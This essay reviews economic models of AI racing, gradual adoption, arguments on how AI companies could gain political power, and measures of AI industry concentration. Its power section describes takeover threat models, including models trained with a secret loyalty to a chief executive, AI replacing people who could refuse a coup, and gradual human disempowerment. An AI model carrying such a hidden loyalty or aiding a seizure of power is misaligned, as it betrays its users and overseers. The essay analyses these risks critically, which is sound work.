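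Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest two other ways to reduce racing. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too, and a government could fund a developer that puts safety first. Such funding could reduce the pressure to race, though it would give the government more power over AI.

### What the race models leave out

Nobody has measured the hostility between OpenAI and Google on a scale from 0 to 1, or the safety level that either company has chosen. Researchers can therefore use these models to estimate whether a change would raise or lower the probability of disaster, but not the probability itself.

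Some of the 2013 model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but a company whose customers pay for reliability might win by being careful. It also assumes a single winner, whereas an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If so, a company loses much less by being cautious and coming second.

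People may not choose as the theory supposes, either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and AI language models play a simple race game. In each round, a company chooses a safe step, which moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 but makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The language models tended toward extreme strategies, while people varied more. But a careless company in this game loses only its own winnings, so the results cannot show how people would act if one company's mistake ruined everyone.

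Even a model that matches what companies do may not explain why they do it. UChicago Harris suggests that the negative-value race helps explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while investing billions. These leaders might also invest because they think the risk is small, or because they believe they can reduce it better than their rivals.

### The Collingridge dilemma and gradual adoption

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies the idea to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risk would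 take or how best to test for it. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, and Amodei now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should now build the capacity to regulate AI because they are so uncertain about what is coming.

Society could also adopt the technology slowly enough that it can still turn back. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out when this is worthwhile. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might not be able to give up language models even after it became clear that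 the models harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

A sector should switch when:

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. In a sector where the damage would exactly cancel the new technology's output, switching after 10 years would raise output by 6 percent, but the expected loss would be 16 percent of the old output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent. The gain is then 13 percent and the expected loss about 11 percent,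 so the sector should already have switched, having reached the break-even point at about 18 years. A sector where the damage would be five times output should wait about 43 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption here because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. When the possible damage is small compared with output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain all these values are, so the example is better support for caution about large, irreversible harms than for any particular number of years.

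Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. If a disaster in the most dangerous sector caused damage worth five times a firm's output, and the firm paid for 2.2 times its output while the public bore the rest, the firm would switch after about 30 years instead of 43. Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which could then be among the first to use the technology when it should be among the last. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A simpler rule would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until its risks looked low enough and let the other sectors adopt it.

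### Arguments against waiting

Even when delaying a new technology is wise, people go without its benefits in the meantime. By the time the most dangerous sector in the example switches, the new technology is almost 30 percent more productive than the old one. Amodei favours strict rules for frontier models but fears delays in putting the models to use. New medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that this process will hold back treatments that AI helps to discover.

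A second argument is that people find some harms only by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same rate however many sectors adopt. Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn from actual use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that laboratory tests can't easily assess. The argument is strongest where mistakes are reversible, so it is weaker for open-weight models. Trying a technology in a few sectors first, which Acemoglu and Lensman suggest as a topic for further work, would reveal some faults at lower risk. It would reveal less about effects that appear only at scale, such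 as those on the whole job market.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release now or test privately and release later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, so both may release early even though they would earn more together by waiting. But if private tests are unreliable and the two products probably share the same faults, each firm may wait for the other to release first and discover them. Competition can therefore cause too little early release as well as too much.

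A third argument is that rivals abroad may not slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the United States should race because other countries are racing or soon will. A model by the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, though it leaves out much of the complexity of the real race. However, if Lawfare is right that knowledge leaks quickly, racing ahead also speeds up the rivals who copy the leader. Slowing down would then slow those rivals too, but not a country that could advance on its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, an agreement to slow down would depend partly on how soon each country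 could detect that the other had broken it.

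## Arguments about how AI companies could gain political power

In the race models, the modeller picks a number to represent the prize for coming first. Some researchers believe the real prize could include power over governments. They describe three ways a company might gain it: a small group could use AI to seize power, governments could gradually stop depending on their citizens, or one developer could get so far ahead in AI research that nobody could restrain it.

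### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who tries to take over a state illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working, and engineers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 12 percent. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is 59 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real officers watch one another before choosing a side, but replacing people with AI still reduces the number who could stop the plot.

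The most direct method is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, but this mainly helps people who already run a government or an army. A company would more likely use secret loyalty, training a model that appears to serve its customers but actually serves the chief executive. An army that bought the model would also get the hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter would not need to control every weapon.

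The third risk they describe is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the most capable models, they would have the equivalent of a huge staff to plan strategy, break into computer systems and design weapons, and outsiders might not know. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give a similar warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They add that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose support someone needs to seize power.

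Someone seeking political power could start by taking over an AI company. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the main impact from automated ai production concentration*, argues that a firm becomes easier to seize as it automates, because employees can resist a takeover by refusing to work only while production depends on them. An outsider, a government or the firm's own chief executive could then gain control of a frontier developer with the help of very few people.

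One objection is that states have armies and courts, and AI companies do not. Governments can also shut off a company's products. *Frontier No More?*, a blog post from the venture-capital firm Madrona, reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline on 12 June 2026 under a US government export order. A company that can lose its best products overnight is far from ruling the country. But such an order works only if officials know what to stop, and they would have no warning of a secret loyalty. State power also offers no protection when the plotter is the head of government, who would be using that power.

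Competition between AI companies helps prevent exclusive access. If several companies have models of similar strength, a government can use one company's model to look for flaws in another's and to defend against attacks. Competition does less to prevent secret loyalty, because an army may still depend on a single supplier for a particular weapon.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that AI will replace people in the jobs where a refusal could stop a coup. It would be weaker if armed forces automated logistics and analysis but kept people in command of weapons at every level, or if auditors could reliably find hidden loyalties that other researchers had planted in test models.

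### Losing influence gradually

The second argument needs no plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. Their reasoning has five main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
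2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work.
3. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, the need for people disappears. Voting and buying also lose force, since people without wages have less to spend and nothing to gain from a strike.
4. Changes in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which leads to more automation.
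5. People eventually cannot change the direction of their society, even if nobody intended this.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. A government that wants a skilled workforce has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, governments would lose much of their reason to keep citizens satisfied.

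Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax are less involved in politics. The comparison is imperfect because in most oil states the government controls the oil, whereas private firms own the leading AI models. A government that relied on a few of those firms for revenue would have to bargain with them, and they could threaten to move their profits elsewhere.

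The argument doesn't by itself show that companies would gain power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that power could pass to AI systems that no one, including their owners, really controls. To gain power, companies would also have to keep a large share of the income from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that, in its simulation, AI owners collect about an eighth of the economy's output as rent, meaning income above what they would earn in a competitive market. The share rises toward a quarter or more if their pricing power grows or AI takes over more of the economy. In the same simulation, taxing the rent leads owners to supply less AI, and output falls to about 78 percent of what it would be without the tax.

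*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as an exception to the pattern of rentier states, because it is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as taxpayers and workers. It is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence that they would survive if the state no longer needed most people's work.

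*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but think a government that no longer depended on voters would lose little by ignoring them or taking away their rights. Retired people are a partial test, because they do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. But most adults still work, so this doesn't settle what would happen if hardly anyone did.

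Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies people also organise, protest and change the law, and fear of a future event can lead them to act long before it happens. He cites the bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. The criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that economic pressure would undermine the politics and culture people would need to resist. But they don't explain who would fight whom, or how a government might change course after losing an election. Jedlička himself thinks the conflict over AI could cause the greatest disruption.

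The claim that human work will lose its value is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60 percent of US output for more than a century. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, labour's share falls to about 40 percent if AI creates few new tasks for people, but recovers to about 60 percent if it creates many. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrial countries it examined, a technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages if markets were competitive. Workers could therefore become richer while the state came to depend on them less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could not even meet their basic needs.

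This argument assumes that states treat people well largely because they need them. The most useful evidence would come from places where AI companies pay a growing share of taxes. If governments there kept expanding public services and political rights, the assumption would look weak. If labour's share of income and taxes held steady as AI spread, the assumption might still be true, but the danger would be more distant.

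### A lead that compounds

The third argument starts from the intelligence feedback loop, in which a company uses AI to build better AI. Chan and colleagues describe how this could produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. These AI systems would improve the software, so the same chips could then run more and better AI researchers.

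Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In a simple model in which AI does all the research:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

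If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the one before, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes about three weeks.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

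Other constraints may well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied this constraint using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It found that extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power under one set of assumptions, but not if experiments must grow with the largest models. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate.

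Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* predicts a significant extra acceleration in AI progress, though a smaller one than in the most extreme forecasts, and says that its results depend heavily on guesswork. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says automated research might only speed up the familiar kind of progress. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close.

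Even a real explosion in AI capabilities wouldn't automatically give the leader a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that any gap between the leader and its rivals could only grow. If a rival follows exactly the same path six months later, the delay stays the same, but once progress is ten times faster, those six months are worth five years of advances at today's pace, and the gap in capability becomes enormous. If progress then slows because it reaches a physical limit, the rival reaches the same limit six months later and the gap closes. To keep its advantage, the leader has to do something during those six months that its rival cannot undo.

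AI companies have encouraged the idea that an early lead could last. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes a May 2026 essay on competition for global leadership in which Anthropic said an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself." The claim also suits a company that wants government support for its efforts to stay ahead.

Whitfill doubts that self-improvement would lock in the leading AI company's position (*Parker Whitfill's quick takes*). Rivals can use the models the leader sells to speed up their own research, which helps them catch up. The leader could keep its best models for internal use, but it would give up the revenue from selling them, and someone might still steal them. This fits the fast following that Goldstein and Salib describe, except that AI would also do much of the followers' work.

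A company would also have to turn its technical lead into political power. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between governments, companies and branches of the state work only while none of them can vastly outthink and outact the others. Their clearest example is a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one. A company starts from a weaker position, because its data centres are large and need electricity, and a government can send police to them. The company would need the government's cooperation, or a way to get what it wanted before officials understood what was happening. Secrecy makes the second route more plausible, because outsiders cannot see the models a company uses only internally.

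The argument's weakest assumption is that the leader can gain a permanent advantage before others catch up. If followers stay the same number of months behind, or get closer, while AI takes over more of the leaders' research, that would be evidence against it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of r.

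### Amodei's warning about companies

Some of these concerns come from people who run AI companies. In his 2026 policy essay, Amodei writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." He fears a government could use automated drones that obey unlawful orders, or AI surveillance that works out private details of every citizen's life. He also fears a company could capture the state or take on some of its functions, and cites the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as precedents.

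The East India Company governed large parts of India with its own army. But it held its powers under a charter from the British state, which took over governing India in 1858. The precedent suggests that a company can rule people who have no say in its decisions, and that a powerful state can eventually remove it, though perhaps only after generations of harm.

Amodei proposes checks on both governments and AI companies. He argues that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous ones against their own people. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would limit the government's advantage from exclusive access. Companies should accept regulation and divide power internally more than private firms usually do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit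 Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has an interest in how readers take this warning. Telling governments not to trust firms like his works against the company. But he also presents Anthropic's structure as part of the answer, and his remedies would let the company keep building the technology he warns about. The trust's ability to restrain the company depends on its legal powers, which Anthropic's public filings describe.

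Amodei writes in the essay that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, so he wants democracies to stay ahead. If a three-year lead is that decisive, it would also matter if a company kept one from its own government. His proposals for outside testing and for reporting safety incidents would help officials notice such a lead, but he doesn't say what they should do if a company were already too far ahead to control.

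### Whether institutions will slow the effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that all such arguments tend to overestimate how fast AI can change society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations need time to change before a new capability has much effect. Drug trials, for example, will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs much faster. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

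Kapoor and colleagues reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove these obstacles and the wish to protect every existing institution from change. They want to reform institutions and put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails. Chan and colleagues partly agree, writing that even AI far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because scientists still need time for experiments and manufacturers need to build supply chains.

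Slow adoption of AI by institutions helps most against a coup that depends on automating an army. A defence ministry that takes ten years to replace its soldiers and officials with AI has ten years to examine the systems it buys. Slow adoption helps less when a plotter needs only a few systems, such as models that can break into communications networks, because the plot does not depend on most of society adopting AI.

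The case for gradual disempowerment already assumes a slow process, so delay doesn't refute it. Delay does give voters and unions more time to respond, which makes the opposition Jedlička expects more likely to succeed. But slow change can also be hard to oppose, because no single decision to automate an office or a police department looks like the moment to resist.

Outside institutions have little effect on how fast a company can improve its own software, so Kapoor and colleagues rely on a different claim about the compounding lead. They argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite a paper by an automated research system that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops usually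 set a lower standard than the main conference. Both results are weak evidence of how AI performs inside a company, where researchers can give it better tools and correct its mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, exclusive access will be rare and competitors will keep catching up with the leader, which would weaken the arguments that a company could stage a coup or hold a lasting lead. Their expectation would be doubtful if developers began to keep their best models for themselves or a few partners for years at a time. Their broader view would lose support if AI agents started producing open-ended research that experts accept, or if governments handed important decisions to AI within months of its becoming available.

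## Measurements of how concentrated the AI industry is

Whether a leading company can keep its lead depends partly on things researchers can measure, such as how many companies build good models, who owns the chips, and how quickly rivals catch up. Estimates of the AI industry's concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) range from about 490 to the maximum of 10,000, depending on the layer of the stack and what the researcher counts.

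### Developers and prices

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of language models on offer rose from 22 to 453. However, the count of developers gives a start-up with a hundred customers the same weight as OpenAI.

A stricter measure counts only developers that offer the best quality available at some price. The OECD calls the models that meet this standard the AI economic frontier. It measures quality with a weighted average of scores on standard tests, and price by what customers pay per token (a short fragment of text) to use the model through an API. The number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, a longer period than the developer count covers. A cheap model of modest quality can be on this frontier, so the rise to 8 doesn't mean that eight companies build frontier models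 in the usual sense.

The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so text that once cost $100 to process would now cost a little over $20. But customers increasingly use AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and consume far more tokens. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens as a chatbot did for the same task, the $100 bill rises to about $200. The OECD warns that the real cost of using AI may therefore be going up, especially for companies that use a lot of it.

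### The same releases counted by company and by country

Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for frontier models released in 2025, counted by developer. A market with about 20 equal-sized firms would have the same HHI. The sample contains 164 models, so it covers a broad group of capable models rather than only the few that lead the field at any moment.

Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 and American organisations 68. Counting by country gives a very different result:

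(79 ÷ 164 × 100)² + (68 ÷ 164 × 100)² = 48.2² + 41.5² ≈ 4,040

The other 17 models have little effect on the score by country, adding about 6 points if each came from a different country and about 107 if they all came from the same one. Either way, the score by country is more than eight times the score by developer. Akimitsu finds that the score by country has risen from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July.

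The score by country matters when governments can control the companies on their territory, as the United States did with its export order against Anthropic in June 2026.

Release counts don't measure how many people use each model. Suppose 20 developers each release eight models, and one of the developers has 90 percent of the customers. The market's concentration score is 500 by releases and more than 8,100 by customers. A low score for releases is good evidence that many organisations know how to build capable models, but weak evidence about how customers are divided among them.

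### Usage and revenue

Akimitsu measures usage with data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests from software to models made by many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19 percent of usage, every other provider had less than 16 percent, and the HHI was 1,149. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of usage and American developers for 33 percent, so the HHI by country was about 5,400.

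Akimitsu uses OpenRouter as a stand-in for the whole market and warns that the data cover only one platform on one day. OpenRouter is also probably unusually competitive, because it offers many models and so attracts customers who want to switch between them. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT in a browser.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, but the comparison leaves out ChatGPT, and the two figures come from different months.

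Tokens also differ in price. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for that model, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. If customers bought the same number of output tokens from each, Anthropic would take in twice as much money. A company can therefore have a small share of usage and a large share of revenue.

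Revenue shares would be more useful for judging which firms can afford the next model, but the OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain. The available evidence suggests that revenue is more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and described the market as an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that open-weight models were starting to challenge. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so a fast-growing company has not yet earned that much in a year.)

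Even accurate revenue shares would soon be out of date. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two firms started with equal revenue and grew by factors of 3.5 and 10, the faster-growing one would have 74 percent of their combined revenue a year later. With growth like this, a leader can quickly lose its position and a new one could quickly become dominant.

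### Chips, cloud computing and capital spending

Scores rise steeply from models to the equipment used to make chips. The table gives Akimitsu's figures, all for 2025 except those on usage. For accelerators he reports only the leading firm's share, 86%, so the table shows the lowest possible score, 86 squared.

| What is counted | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
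| Frontier model releases | Not reported | About 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
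| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The difference in concentration between models and chipmaking is so large that better data probably wouldn't reverse it. Small differences in the table mean much less, because the rows measure different things. The OpenRouter row measures activity on one platform and the cloud infrastructure row measures revenue, so their scores of 1,149 and 1,410 don't show that the model market is more competitive than the cloud market.

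The OECD gives higher shares for 2023, with the three largest providers holding 74 percent of the cloud market and Nvidia holding 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The lower figures for 2025 come from different sources, which may define the markets differently, so they don't show that the shares fell.

Capital investment is another sign of which companies can keep competing. The five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and a forecast cited by the OECD puts the 2026 total at $660 billion, 65 percent more. Not all of this is for AI, and heavy spending doesn't guarantee success, but the figures give an idea of how much a newcomer would need to spend to own its data centres. The OECD adds that large firms with their own infrastructure may cope with rising energy costs and tighter credit better than smaller rivals.

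### Who owns computing power and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Epoch adds up different chips by converting each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors based on top speed, which is only a rough guide to how well a chip does real work.

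Some of the ownership figures are estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result against their capital spending.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, both for research and to serve customers.

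| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The best estimate for OpenAI is the highest, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either company could have been ahead. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that the five developers together probably used less than half.

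The HHI depends heavily on which of these totals a researcher uses. If the five developers were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,200, above the US threshold for high concentration. But a market of five firms always has an HHI of at least 2,000, even if their shares are equal. If the same five used 45 percent of all AI computing power, they would contribute only about 450 points to a worldwide index.

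OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. Anthropic has some protection because it can also rent from others, including SpaceX, which now rents out part of its capacity. But a developer that rents can lose computing power if a supplier stops renting to it, a risk Google does not face.

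Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Yet they released 48 percent of that year's frontier models in Akimitsu's sample. One explanation is that building a capable model takes much less computing power than serving it to everyone who wants it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's capacity and it stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which could spread Chinese models widely, but the companies with the computers to run them would collect much of the income.

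### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a direct test of fast following. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests, then finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the largest owners of computing power, so even open-weight models can come from companies that are already powerful.

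The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Comparing models on the day their weights came out is therefore a better way to look for a trend. On that day, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. These few examples do not show a steady increase in the lag at release.

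Other methods give somewhat different answers. Willison cites a different score from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro got 55 in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which got 58. A Mozilla report put Chinese models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Cloutier and colleagues object to using any single set of tests for models of all ages, because each test suits the models of its time. An old test may be so easy that the newest models get similar scores, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

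Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If a closed developer kept a model private for two months before selling it, an open-weight model that seemed three months behind would really be five months behind.

### METR's estimate of progress inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked at Anthropic and got a rare look at unreleased models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores and data on computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is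 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

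The acceleration is much harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If so, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If only software progress has sped up, it must be advancing two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments.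 If both matter equally, then:

speed-up in researchers' work = (speed-up in software progress)²

This gives a speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's result depends on how far she assumes extra work can make up for scarce computing power. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

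According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report before publication, and used it to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of what might slow progress down.

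METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind those conclusions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence is open to more than one interpretation.

If the estimate is right, a lag measured in days understates how far followers have fallen behind. At twice the old speed, a leader makes as much progress in 93 days as it used to make in 186.

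### Which measures bear on power

Most of these figures can be right at once because they measure different things. A customer worried about prices needs to know whether another model is good enough and how hard it would be to switch. The open-weight lag and the OECD's price frontier are more useful here than the number of releases, though neither measures how hard it is to switch. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes that competition authorities use a dashboard with separate indices for market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in firms' positions, switching, and access to important inputs. This would make it harder for officials to declare a market healthy because of one low score, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each index. Aoki expects the right weights to vary between technologies and over time.

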